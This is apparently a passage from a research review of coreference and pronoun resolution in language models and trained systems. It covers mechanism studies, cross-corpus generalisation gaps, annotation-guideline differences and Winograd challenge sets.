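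If the technician is "he", the stereotype supports the right answer. "He" then scores 3 against 2.5 for "she" and wins with about 60% probability. The same added sentence can therefore cause an error for one pronoun and leave the answer correct for another. The one-person text cannot reveal this, because binding and recency always agree there. A model that only repeats the latest pronoun could also score high on such texts.

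### What "91% to 99.5%" measures

Trinley and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each of the ten models and report that the mixture accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour. These figures measure how similar the mixture's probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" are to the model's own, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), rather than the share of answers predicted correctly. If the model gave "he" 55% and "she" 45%, and the mixture gave the reverse, the similarity would be about 0.99 even though their most likely pronouns differ.

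Simpler mixtures also score high:

| Mechanisms included | Average similarity | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.96 | 0.915 to 0.995 |
| Recency and stereotype | 0.96 | 0.915 to 0.994 |
| Stereotype only | 0.94 | 0.870 to 0.991 |
| Recency only | 0.94 | 0.856 to 0.985 |
| Binding only | 0.89 | 0.700 to 0.980 |

Leaving binding out of the formula makes almost no difference to the fit. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and that binding can even add noise. The first conclusion is plausible, but the formula is biased towards it because recency and stereotype each get three weights, one per pronoun, while binding gets only one. The extra weights can also capture a general preference for a particular pronoun. The evidence that binding adds noise is that the fit for OLMo 2 13B improved from 0.953 to 0.975 without it. But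 the full formula with a binding weight of zero is the same as the smaller one, so its worse score may only reflect imperfect fitting.

The mixture also describes how the models behave under intervention. To collect the probabilities, the researchers overwrote all the activations at a chosen layer, without using the directions they had learned. Even if the mixture fits those results well, it may describe the models' ordinary answers less well.

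### Are there really three mechanisms?

The best evidence for separate mechanisms would be that each set of directions works only on its own diagnostic set. The recency directions come closest. In Gemma 2 9B, they succeeded on 99% of the items in the recency set, 12% in the binding set and none in the stereotype set. The binding and stereotype directions tended to succeed and fail on the same sets, and Trinley and colleagues say they behave like one overlapping group.

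Binding looks weakest in this test. On the set meant to isolate it, the recency directions had the highest success rate in four of the six models, and the stereotype directions did in the other two. The experiment therefore supports a distinction between copying the latest pronoun and retrieving one through the occupation, but it does not clearly show that the models store a stated pronoun separately from a stereotyped one.

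A test of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, suggests the same thing. Switching off 11 selected heads in OLMo 2 1B cut its accuracy from 94% to 16% on 50 texts with a technician and a customer, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 percentage points. A few heads clearly matter for retrieving the technician's pronoun in that model. In the published example, though, "he" is both the stated pronoun and the stereotyped one, so the heads could be part of either mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, the selected heads mattered no more than random ones.

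Trinley and colleagues defined a model's stereotype for each occupation as the pronoun it chose without context. OLMo 2 1B chose "he" for every occupation, including nurse and receptionist, and Qwen 2.5 7B chose "he" for every occupation except nurse, so for these two models the measured stereotype is little more than a preference for "he". Qwen's 95% success rate is hard to interpret because a model that always answered "he" would score nearly 100%.

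In other models, the supposed stereotype in the model's no-context choices does not predict which pronouns it gets right after a second person is added to the text. OLMo 2 7B chose "she" for nearly every occupation without context, but after the added sentence it got 99% of the "he" items right and only 33% of the "she" items. Llama 3.1 8B rarely chose "they" without context but got 97% of the "they" items right after the added sentence. These models clearly prefer some pronouns, but the preference may depend more on the prompt than on the occupation.

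*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a general concern about the search method, which treats a well-fitting alignment as sufficient evidence that a network implements the hypothesis. The search trains the directions to produce the predicted answers, so some success is expected. Trinley and colleagues guarded against this by testing on held-out items, but they also used those items to choose the best layer, which makes the reported rates somewhat optimistic. A useful control would be to train directions for a mechanism that nobody expects to exist and see how often swaps using those directions succeed.

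Two other studies support the broader idea of competing mechanisms. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. Earlier work on short lists had suggested that models find the answer by its position. In a test with 20 groups of three linked items, position worked well for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle of the list, where the model relied more on other mechanisms. A combination of three mechanisms matched the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. Here too, a mechanism that was adequate for short texts became unreliable in longer ones, although none of the three involved stereotypes.

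In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) found attention heads that link "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary" in prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". Other heads use this kind of information to choose between a singular and a plural pronoun. This is more direct evidence that models represent links between mentions. However, for the intervention tests they kept only the plural prompts on which a model had predicted a plural pronoun, so the results do not show how often those links fail.

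All three studies of model internals used texts made from templates. In ordinary writing, people have names, descriptions vary, and the latest pronoun often refers to the person under discussion, so relying on the latest pronoun may cause fewer errors there than in RUFF.

### Which words account for the difference

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tried a simpler way to check whether models use the right cue. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few key words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Each prompt contained both sentences and labelled one grammatical and the other ungrammatical, and a second prompt reversed the labels by swapping the sentences. The researchers then measured how much the perplexity of each word changed between the prompts. A word's perplexity is 1 divided by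 the probability the model gives it, so an unexpected word has a high perplexity. The basic measure is

share due to key words = change in perplexity on the key words / total change on all words

Prins and colleagues tested four small models without instruction training. On the "herself/himself" pairs, the models usually preferred the correct prompt, but the key words explained at most about half of the change when the measure was adjusted for sentence length. On a set of ambiguous sentences, including some with ambiguous pronouns, the key words sometimes explained all of the change. The researchers conclude that the models also rely on cues other than the expected linguistic ones.

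This evidence is weak for pronouns. Swapping the two sentences changes the context of every word in them, and "Katherine can't help" is easier to predict the second time it appears, so some of the change will fall on the shared words even if the model handles the pronoun properly. In the researchers' check with nonsense words, where the one real word should have explained nearly everything, the adjusted share rarely went above 0.6. The result for "herself/himself", about half, is not far below that. These sentences also contain only one person, so they cannot show whether a model would keep the right pronoun if a second person appeared.

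## Testing trained systems on other corpora and other types of reference

Template-based texts like those in RUFF isolate one pronoun at a time, but a trained coreference system has to resolve every mention in a document. The usual way to check whether such a system generalises is to train it on one corpus, most often OntoNotes, and score it on another. The score nearly always falls, often by 15 points or more. The new corpus usually differs in both subject matter and annotation guidelines, so either could be the cause.

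### Mentions already seen in training

Moosavi and Strube (2017), in *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution*, measured how much the OntoNotes test set overlaps with the training set. They counted how many of the coreferring names and noun phrases in the test set, excluding pronouns, also corefer in the training data. The share ranged from 37% in telephone conversations to 76% in the New Testament.

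They then removed one genre from the training data and tested on that genre. The table gives CoNLL F1 for deep-coref, the best neural system of the time, and for a rule-based system that needs no training.

| Test genre | deep-coref, genre included in training | deep-coref, genre left out | Rule-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Testament | 75.6 | 66.1 | 65.0 |
| Weblogs | 61.5 | 57.2 | 53.8 |

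Deep-coref lost almost all of its 10-point lead over the rule-based system when the New Testament was removed from its training data. On WikiCoref, a set of 30 Wikipedia articles annotated under the OntoNotes guidelines, it led by only 1.4 points, compared with 10 on the OntoNotes test set.

Moosavi and Strube suspected that the system was memorising pairs of words. In the development set, it linked 49 pairs of common-noun phrases whose main nouns differed. The training data contained 44 of those pairs, and the other five links were all wrong.

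Five pairs are very few, though, and deep-coref could still make a wrong link between names it had seen paired in training. When it linked two names, the training data contained the pair in 82% of the correct links and 73% of the wrong ones. The rule-based system also linked many pairs that occur in the training data, although it never used that data, so the high share of familiar pairs comes partly from OntoNotes itself. Familiar words cannot explain the whole effect either, because a version of another system, cort, with no word features still lost five points on the New Testament when that genre was missing from training.

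deep-coref is older than BERT. Later systems start from language models that have processed far more text, which might have cured the problem.

### One system, eight datasets

In *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution*, Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues (2021) trained a system built on such a language model on three corpora separately and tested each version on eight datasets. The training corpora were OntoNotes; PreCo, which consists of reading passages from English exams; and LitBank, which covers the openings of 100 literary works and marks only people, places, organisations and a few other kinds of entity. The test datasets included television scripts, WikiCoref and questions from Quiz Bowl, a trivia competition. All scores below are CoNLL F1.

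| Trained on | OntoNotes | LitBank | PreCo | TV scripts | WikiCoref | Quiz Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 79.0 | 54.8 | 44.3 | 49.8 | 59.6 | 36.8 |
| LitBank | 56.6 | 77.2 | 46.8 | 53.3 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| PreCo | 58.8 | 50.3 | 87.8 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| All three, with changes described below | 79.6 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 | 45.5 |

Each single-corpus version did far better on its own corpus than on any other in the table. But the version trained on LitBank scored highest on the Quiz Bowl trivia questions, even though LitBank supplied only 80 training documents, all from literature.

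Singletons, the entities mentioned only once, explain this result. OntoNotes leaves them unmarked, but they make up 26% of the mentions in Quiz Bowl and 52% in PreCo. The OntoNotes version had learned to leave them out and scored 0.4 on Quiz Bowl's singletons, compared with 44.9 for the LitBank version. The ranking changed on clusters of two or more mentions, where the PreCo version scored 50.3, the OntoNotes version 43.9 and the LitBank version 41.2. The LitBank version was good at picking out the right mentions because LitBank and Quiz Bowl annotate similar kinds of entity, but it was no better than the others at linking them.

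Toshniwal and colleagues tried to make up for the singletons missing from OntoNotes by adding 60,000 artificial ones to the training data. They chose phrases that a mention detector rated highly but the annotators had not marked. Without any new text or human annotation, the score rose from 44.0 to 49.1 on PreCo and from 36.4 to 40.1 on Quiz Bowl, but it fell by three points on television scripts. *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations* (2025) still lists missing singletons as a frequent reason why systems trained on OntoNotes fail elsewhere.

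The version trained on all three corpora also had artificial singletons and speaker names. It averaged 70.0 across the eight datasets, against 60.3 for an OntoNotes version that also had speaker names. Most of that gain came from the three datasets that were in its training data. On the other five, the average rose only from 60.9 to 62.9. Speaker names alone raised the OntoNotes version's score on television scripts from 49.8 to 58.7, so some of its apparent weakness on dialogue came from missing information about who was talking.

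### Keeping the OntoNotes rules and changing the genre

Testing the effect of genre alone requires new texts annotated under the old rules. Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes (2021) produced such a corpus, OntoGUM, by converting the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM), which had 168 documents in 12 genres, including vlogs, travel guides, textbooks and fiction. GUM's guidelines are broader than those of OntoNotes, but because the GUM corpus also has hand-checked grammatical analyses, a program could find and remove the links and mentions that OntoNotes does not allow.

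GUM and OntoGUM contain the same texts annotated under different guidelines. *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes, 2021) gives an example from a story in which Rachel Rook takes Carroll "home" to meet her parents, who live on "a farm several miles outside of town", later called "the farm". GUM puts all three expressions in one cluster. OntoNotes does not allow a phrase with "a" to refer back to anything, so the conversion to OntoGUM splits the cluster before "a farm". That leaves {a farm, the farm} and drops "home", unless "home" has an earlier antecedent.

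Different guidelines can considerably change the score of the same answer. Suppose a system returns exactly the OntoNotes cluster. Scored against OntoGUM, it gets a B³ F1 of 1. Against GUM, its precision is still 1, but its recall is (0 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = 0.44, because "home" is missing and each of the other two mentions is in a cluster with only two of the three correct mentions. The F1 is 0.62.

The conversion seems accurate. Three annotators, one of whom had worked on OntoNotes, annotated three of the documents from scratch. Their clusters agreed with the program's at about 92 CoNLL F1, roughly how well people agree with each other on OntoNotes. After discussion, they attributed eight errors in 371 mentions to the program.

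Zhu and colleagues ran two systems on the converted corpus. One used SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, and had been the best on OntoNotes. The other was the rule-based dcoref.

| Test | SpanBERT system | dcoref |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 79.6 | 57.8 |
| OntoGUM, all genres | 64.6 | 39.7 |
| Vlogs | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| News | 60.6 | 45.3 |
| How-to guides | 57.4 | 29.2 |
| Textbooks | 55.5 | 32.3 |

So a 15-point drop remained with the guidelines held as constant as anyone is likely to get them. It was not a matter of formal versus informal writing. About 30% of OntoNotes is newswire, but the SpanBERT system did worse on OntoGUM's recent Wikinews articles than on transcripts of people talking to a camera. (It still made odd mistakes there, such as linking a radiologist's "ultrasounds" to some cough drops.)

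Zhu and colleagues suggest that pronouns made the vlogs easy. Pronouns are 66% of the mentions in vlogs and 19% in news, and systems generally find and link them more easily than nouns. The Reddit posts and how-to guides don't fit this explanation well, since about half of their mentions are pronouns but they rank ninth and eleventh of the twelve genres. The corpus has only five vlogs and five textbooks, so the order of the genres could easily change with different documents.

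dcoref's drop of 18 points is awkward for a simple story about memorisation, because dcoref has no training data to memorise. But it depends on other programs to label names and parts of speech, and those favour newswire. Some of the fall may also mean that OntoGUM is just harder. There is no reported human score by genre to settle this.

*GENTLE* (Aoyama, Behzad and colleagues, 2023) annotates 26 documents under GUM's guidelines in eight genres that GUM lacks, including medical notes, mathematical proofs, poetry and threat letters. On every task, including coreference, systems trained on GUM did much worse in at least some of these genres. In the proofs, 24% of the words never occur in GUM, compared with 5% in the threat letters. Singletons make up 13% of mentions in the proofs and 49% in dictionary entries, so even under fixed guidelines a system has to adjust to how often things are mentioned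 again. Agreement between human annotators also varied by genre.

### What each corpus counts as coreference

Outside families like these, the guidelines differ, and some of the OntoNotes rules would surprise most readers. *Can we Fix the Scope for Coreference?* (Zeldes, 2021) gives the example of a newspaper story that calls "program trading" "a racket" and later says that "program trading" creates "deviant swings". OntoNotes does not link the two mentions, because it treats a noun phrase with no article as generic, but it would link a later "it" to either of them. A system thus has to learn that a phrase can be an antecedent for a pronoun but not for a repetition of itself.

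The designers of OntoNotes wanted agreement between annotators above 90%, so they concentrated on cases on which people agree easily. Zeldes accepts that this worked but argues that the restriction discards useful information. In "Cinnamon basil really does smell like the sweet spice", for example, GUM links "cinnamon" and "the sweet spice", and a reader or a program can learn from the link what cinnamon is. OntoNotes lacks this link because it excludes common nouns that modify another noun.

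Two corpora can mark very different numbers of mentions in the same text. *Moving on from OntoNotes* (Xia and Van Durme, 2021) gives an example from a news article that is in both OntoNotes and ARRAU, another annotated corpus. In a sentence about Haruki Murakami's novel *A Wild Sheep Chase*, OntoNotes marks three mentions and ARRAU marks twelve, including "the Pacific" and "320 pages".

In *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models*, Porada and colleagues examined seven English datasets to find out how far such differences account for failures to generalise. They used two terms from the social sciences. A *construct* is the thing a researcher wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or, here, coreference. An *operationalisation* is the procedure for measuring it, such as a set of annotation instructions. Datasets can differ in either.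 Whether a verb can corefer with a noun phrase is a question about the construct. OntoNotes allows this, but its annotators mark only the verb instead of the whole verb phrase, which is a choice of operationalisation made to improve agreement between annotators. Porada and colleagues acknowledge that other rules, such as those on noun modifiers, could belong under either heading.

The three largest datasets, OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives, were used to train systems. Phrase Detectives contains Wikipedia articles, fiction and technical text, and players of an online game annotated its training part. The other four datasets, OntoGUM, LitBank, ARRAU and MMC (a set of television transcripts), were used only for testing. The three training sets differ most clearly on four types of expression.

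| Type | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic nouns ("dogs can bark") | Linked only to a pronoun or definite phrase, or in a headline | Linked | Linked |
| "X is Y" ("he is the teacher") | Not linked | Linked | Marked, but not as coreference |
| Nested mentions ("he himself") | Only the larger mention, if both have the same main word | Both marked | Allowed in some constructions |
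| Noun modifiers ("Taiwan authorities") | Proper names only | All | No explicit limit |

One PreCo passage says that melting permafrost can destroy "trees and forests" and then explains that "trees" fall into holes in the ground. A strong system trained on OntoNotes did not link the two mentions of trees, which was correct under the rules it had learned.

Putting corpora into one file format does not remove such differences by itself. CorefUD, which does this on a large scale, now covers 33 datasets in 19 languages, according to *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026). A common format makes it much easier to run a system on all of them, but it does not link the generic nouns that some annotators left unlinked.

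### The gap overall and the gap by type

Porada and colleagues define two measures of how much a system loses on a new dataset. Let f be the system's score, X the test set from the corpus it trained on, and Y a test set from another corpus. The aggregate generalisation gap is

AGG = |f(X) − f(Y)|

If Xₜ and Yₜ are the parts of those test sets that involve one type of coreference t, such as generic nouns, the type generalisation gap is

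TGG = |f(Xₜ) − f(Yₜ)|

They used B³ F1 for f. They scored each type by averaging recall over only the annotated mentions of that type, and precision over only the system's predicted mentions of that type. If the gap for a type is much larger than the aggregate gap, the system has particular trouble with that type in the new dataset.

LingMess, an encoder-based system trained on OntoNotes, scored 79.5 on the OntoNotes test set and 64.2 on PreCo, an aggregate gap of 15.3 points. On generic nouns, its score fell from 54.1 to 12.0, a type gap of 42.1 points.

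Another natural comparison keeps the test set fixed and varies the training data, and it gives different numbers. On PreCo's generic nouns, LingMess scores 12.0 when trained on OntoNotes and 70.5 when trained on PreCo, a difference of 58.5. The gap values that Porada and colleagues tabulate come from this comparison, even though their formulas describe the other one.

| Type | OntoNotes-trained, on OntoNotes | OntoNotes-trained, on PreCo | Gap by the formula | PreCo-trained, on PreCo | Difference between the two versions on PreCo |
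|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 79.5 | 64.2 | 15.3 | 76.3 | 12.1 |
| Generic nouns | 54.1 | 12.0 | 42.1 | 70.5 | 58.5 |
| Noun modifiers | 81.0 | 5.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| "X is Y" | 50.0 | 0.8 | 49.2 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| Nested mentions | 55.6 | 11.6 | 44.0 | 55.9 | 44.3 |

The formula keeps the system fixed, so its result can also reflect how hard each test set is. Comparing two versions on one test set removes that problem, but it introduces another, because the PreCo version had practice with PreCo's vocabulary and style as well as its rules, and it had 13 times as many training documents. Both comparisons agree here that the four disputed types are where the OntoNotes version fails worst. (The 50.0 for "X is Y" sentences means little, as OntoNotes has only 12 such mentions in its test set.)

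These types make up about 34% of the coreferring mentions in PreCo, which in principle is enough to account for the whole drop. On OntoNotes, LingMess had 77.6% recall and 81.6% precision. If it did just as well on the other 66% of PreCo's mentions and found none of the disputed ones, its recall would be about 51% and its F1 about 63, close to the 64.2 it scored. This calculation is rough, because LingMess did find a few of the disputed mentions, and PreCo's simple exam passages may be easier than news in other respects, which could hide a real loss.

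The results in the opposite direction are better evidence that the systems were following the annotation rules of their training corpora. On the OntoNotes test set, the version trained on PreCo recalled 52.9% on generic nouns, compared with 47.0% for the version trained on OntoNotes. Its precision was only 8.1% because it made many links that OntoNotes does not annotate. It also predicted 1,158 mentions in "X is Y" sentences. One such sentence was "One of the two honorable guests in the studio is Professor Zhou Hanhug", where few readers would call the link a mistake.

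### Failures that remain under shared guidelines

OntoGUM can test this explanation because it is meant to follow the OntoNotes rules. If different rules caused most of the loss on PreCo, a system trained on OntoNotes should lose much less on OntoGUM. But LingMess fell from 79.5 on OntoNotes to 65.7 on OntoGUM, a drop of 13.8 points that is nearly as large as the one on PreCo. LinkAppend, which is built on a 13-billion-parameter language model, fell from 82.6 to 69.9.

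LingMess again did badly on the disputed types. It scored 20.4 on generic nouns, down from 54.1 on OntoNotes, and 47.5 on noun modifiers, down from 81.0. But these types are rare in OntoGUM, with 169 generic nouns and 64 modifiers among 2,707 mentions. B³ recall is an average over mentions, so if LingMess had recalled both types as well as it did on OntoNotes, its overall recall would have been about 3 points higher. Its recall fell 18 points, from 77.6% to 59.3%, so most of the loss was on other mentions, about which the two corpora have no known disagreement.

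This is the best evidence in these studies that trained systems have trouble with new genres themselves. It fits Moosavi and Strube's 2017 finding that leaving the New Testament out of training lowered deep-coref's score, even though the guidelines and the team of annotators stayed the same.

Two corpora can follow the same written rules and still be annotated differently. The program that produced OntoGUM removed links between a phrase and a pronoun inside it. All the systems predicted some of these links, and Porada and colleagues judged many of the predictions correct, such as the link between "the bed itself" and "itself". With only two nested mentions left in the OntoGUM test set, the systems scored between 0 and 4 on that type. Porada later added that fixed conversion rules may not give the same result as human annotation from the guidelines, but that there are too few cases to be sure.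 Disputes over a few nested mentions can't account for a loss of 14 points.

### When the ranking changes

The ranking of systems, as well as their absolute scores, can change from one dataset to another. LinkAppend beat the OntoNotes-trained LingMess on OntoNotes, on OntoGUM and on four of the remaining five test sets, but on LitBank LingMess scored 65.5 CoNLL F1 and LinkAppend 64.3.

Porada and colleagues offer an explanation based on how LitBank is annotated, not on its texts being literary. LingMess tends to predict fewer mentions, which usually lowers its recall. But LitBank's annotations cover only some kinds of entity, and systems lose points for linking anything else, so predicting fewer mentions helps there. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the difference of 1.2 points may be due to chance, since LitBank has only ten test documents.

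The same reservation applies to the whole study, which Porada and colleagues acknowledge is correlational. They found that systems fail most on the types of coreference that the datasets treat differently, but they did not change one annotation rule while keeping everything else the same. The datasets also differ in period, subject matter, size and annotators, and any of these could be related to how often a type occurs and how hard it is.

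### Finding mentions and linking them

*Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* (Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli, 2026) compared three copies of the same system, Maverick, one trained on OntoNotes, one on LitBank and one on PreCo. The system's design therefore could not explain any difference between them. The paper also separately scored the two tasks that CoNLL F1 combines. The mention score measures how well a system finds the annotated mentions. The link score measures how well it decides which mentions belong together when it is given the correct ones.

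Another program sorted the mentions into 29 categories, such as people, events and diseases. Gatti and colleagues averaged the scores over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. This average can differ greatly from a score over all mentions, particularly on LitBank, where 83% of mentions refer to people. The table gives both scores for the LitBank test set.

| Trained on | Mentions, average over categories | Links, average over categories | Mentions, all together | Links, all together |
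|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| LitBank | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| PreCo | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

By the category average, the OntoNotes copy is much worse than the LitBank copy at finding LitBank's mentions, 0.48 against 0.78, but links them equally well once it has them. When all links count equally, it links them better than the LitBank copy, probably in part because OntoNotes supplied 35 times as many training documents. The separate scores suggest that the OntoNotes copy follows characters through a novel well and mainly differs from LitBank over what to mark. It loses precision every time it marks an object or an idea that LitBank's annotators had to ignore. A researcher who had only the CoNLL F1 might have concluded that a system trained mostly on news cannot follow characters through a novel.

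Linking does not always transfer this well. The OntoNotes copy's link score, averaged over categories, was 0.77 on its own corpus and 0.57 on PreCo. Its score over all links together fell from 0.92 to 0.77. Even when the correct mentions are supplied, some differences in the rules remain. PreCo's correct mentions include generic nouns and both halves of "X is Y" sentences, which a system trained on OntoNotes has learned not to link. The LitBank copy failed to link "colon cancer" and "the cancer" even when given both mentions, presumably because it had almost never seen a disease in a cluster.

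Gatti and colleagues also ran a small experiment that comes much closer to isolating the effect of the annotation rules. They had GPT-5.1 write three stories of about 2,000 words in the style of LitBank, with plenty of plants, illnesses, money and other things that LitBank does not annotate. They annotated the stories once with LitBank's restrictions and once without, then added each version separately to LitBank's training data, so that only the annotation differed.

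| Training data | CoNLL F1 on PreCo | CoNLL F1 on OntoNotes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LitBank | 45.5 | 51.7 | 48.6 |
| LitBank and the stories, restricted annotation | 44.7 | 51.9 | 48.3 |
| LitBank and the stories, unrestricted annotation | 49.7 | 52.5 | 51.1 |

The extra text did not help the system under the restricted rules. Under the unrestricted rules, the average rose by 2.5 points from three documents, and most of the improvement was in finding mentions. This is direct evidence that guidelines alone can change a score on other corpora. The size of the gain is uncertain because each version seems to have been trained only once, and nearly all of the gain was on PreCo.

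If finding mentions is the main obstacle, teaching a system only which mentions to mark should recover a good part of the loss. Gandhi, Field and Strubell (2022) tried this on medical notes and child welfare notes in *Annotating Mentions Alone Enables Efficient Domain Adaptation for Coreference Resolution*. Annotators worked nearly twice as fast when they marked mentions without grouping them into clusters, and for the same annotation time, the resulting systems' average F1 was 7% to 14% higher.

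Xia and Van Durme found that fully annotating just five or ten documents from a new corpus is often enough to get good results from a system already trained on another. Ten documents can teach a system what to mark, but they contain too little text to teach it much about medicine or the law. The quick recovery therefore suggests that a good part of the original drop in scores came from differences in annotation guidelines. It doesn't prove this, because even ten documents also introduce the most common new words.

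## Does success on constructed puzzles carry over to ordinary text?

Coreference systems lose accuracy when they are tested on a different kind of ordinary text from the kind they were trained on. Many claims about language models generalize even further, from Winograd problems that researchers wrote as a test to pronouns in general.

### The argument for Winograd problems

Terry Winograd's original 1972 example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Readers seem to work this out from what they know about permits, protests and officials. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that a program would need the same kind of knowledge.

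*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, co-written by Davis and Morgenstern, restates the reasoning behind the challenge. One problem in the collection requires working out which of two stacked sacks someone has to move first. Another requires working out who is ungrateful when one man has paid for another's education. The proposers believed that a program able to reason with such varied knowledge would also know a great deal more and have some way of learning the rest. They also liked that the task was natural, since someone reading a good Winograd sentence should not notice that the pronoun is ambiguous, whereas few people ever have to label one sentence as contradicting another. Marking the answers is also trivial, unlike judging a conversation in the Turing test.

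The inference from solving the problems to having the knowledge is weak, and critics questioned it early. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques but no progress on understanding. He admired Winograd's sentence but called it "just one type of example among thousands of types". At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the proposers whether success on these problems alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student with the right resources could find a solution.

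Hovy was right. When the challenge ran as a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% with a pretrained language model, and by November another team had reached 90.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, with Kocijan as first author, concedes that the critics were correct and that solving the problems is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence. The scores cannot establish whether the models have common sense.

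### The challenge-set assumption

A more modest claim could survive that verdict. Researchers regarded Winograd problems as the hard cases of pronoun resolution, so a system that solves them should manage ordinary pronouns too, whatever it knows about the world. Porada and Cheung turned this idea into a statement that an experiment can test:

U(A, C) > U(B, C) ⟹ U(A, D) > U(B, D)

Here C is the challenge set, D is another dataset for the same task, A and B are two systems, and U is a measure of performance such as accuracy. If A scores higher than B on C, as measured by U, A should also score higher than B on D. This claim is only about ranking, so both systems may score higher or lower on D than on C without violating it. One pair of systems whose ranking reverses between C and D is enough to show that the claim does not always hold.

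A program that solves hard constructed puzzles may still fail on ordinary text, because difficulty depends on the solver as well as the problem. A language model may easily solve problems that were hard for the programs of 2011, yet fail on pronouns that those programs handled easily and that no one thought worth putting in a test.

### Eleven datasets in one format

To compare systems on both kinds of material, Porada and Cheung converted 11 datasets to a single format with a passage, a marked pronoun and two candidate antecedents. Six consist of attested text. The other five are Winograd-type sets, although one, KnowRef, falls somewhere in between because its makers used rules to alter real forum posts.

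For the annotated corpora, a program searched for third-person pronouns and demonstratives such as "this". It kept a pronoun if exactly one of its antecedents occurred in the same sentence or the previous two. It then picked a wrong candidate at random from the other entities in the passage. Many of the questions are probably easy, because a random candidate will often differ from the right one in gender or number.

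In the first comparison, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters generally beat dcoref, the rule-based program, on both constructed puzzles and ordinary text. This supported the assumption that success on the puzzles carries over. Llama's accuracy varied across the four prompts tested, and its results were erratic with the prompt that required it to label a whole passage. Other model families gave the same overall result.

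The second comparison did not. Porada and Cheung gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a question prompt with 32 solved examples and compared it with Maverick, a far smaller system that its developers had fine-tuned on OntoNotes. The last column shows the two combined. The table leaves out the eleventh dataset, which has only 80 problems.

| Dataset | Material | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
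|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | Attested | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| OntoGUM | Attested | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| PreCo | Attested | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ARRAU | Attested | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GAP | Attested | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| KnowRef | Altered forum posts | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DPR | Constructed | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Winograd set, SuperGLUE version | Constructed | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
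| Winograd set, 273 problems | Constructed | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WinoGrande, items about people | Constructed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Llama leads by 4 to 20 points on the four constructed sets, and Maverick leads by 3 to 11 on the five attested ones. On the 273 Winograd problems, the difference is 11 points, or about 30 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance. The results on KnowRef resemble those on attested text, perhaps because its sentences began as real posts.

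The two systems also differ in which material is hard for them. Averaged over datasets, Maverick's accuracy is 21 points lower on constructed problems than on attested text, while Llama's is only four points lower. Llama even did worse on the Wikipedia pronouns in GAP than on the original Winograd set.

Porada and Cheung also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on puzzles from the WinoGrande and DPR training sets. This made the difference between its results on puzzles and on ordinary text even larger.

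### Why the ranking changes

Gender and number often reveal the answer in ordinary text, unlike in Winograd problems, so one possible explanation is that Llama makes too little use of them. Porada and Cheung tested this on ARRAU, whose annotators recorded such features, by adding statements to the prompt like "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male."

| Added to the prompt | Accuracy on ARRAU development data |
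|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.87 |
| Number | 0.85 |
| Type of entity (person, organisation, place) | 0.86 |
| Distance between the mentions | 0.84 |
| The correct answer | 0.99 |

None of the four features made much difference, so missing information about gender or number is unlikely to be the main cause of Llama's errors. The last row is a check that the model can use added statements at all, but it is a lenient check because repeating an answer is easier than applying a rule about gender.

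Porada and Cheung hypothesize that Winograd problems happen to resemble the task language models are trained on, which is to predict the words that fit a text. In a Winograd problem, the right antecedent is also the phrase that fits best in the pronoun's place, as "the trophy" does before "is too big". This is less often true of pronouns in ordinary text. In "Maria lent her bicycle to a colleague", "her" refers to Maria, but nobody would write "Maria lent Maria's bicycle". Winograd problems therefore don't test whether a model can resolve a pronoun when the antecedent would fit poorly in its place.

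This hypothesis is plausible but untested. It also assumes that Llama's skill at prediction carries over to answering questions, since Llama answered questions in this experiment rather than filling in blanks. To test the hypothesis, researchers could sort ordinary pronouns by how natural the sentence sounds when the antecedent replaces the pronoun, then check whether Llama's errors concentrate where the sentence sounds unnatural.

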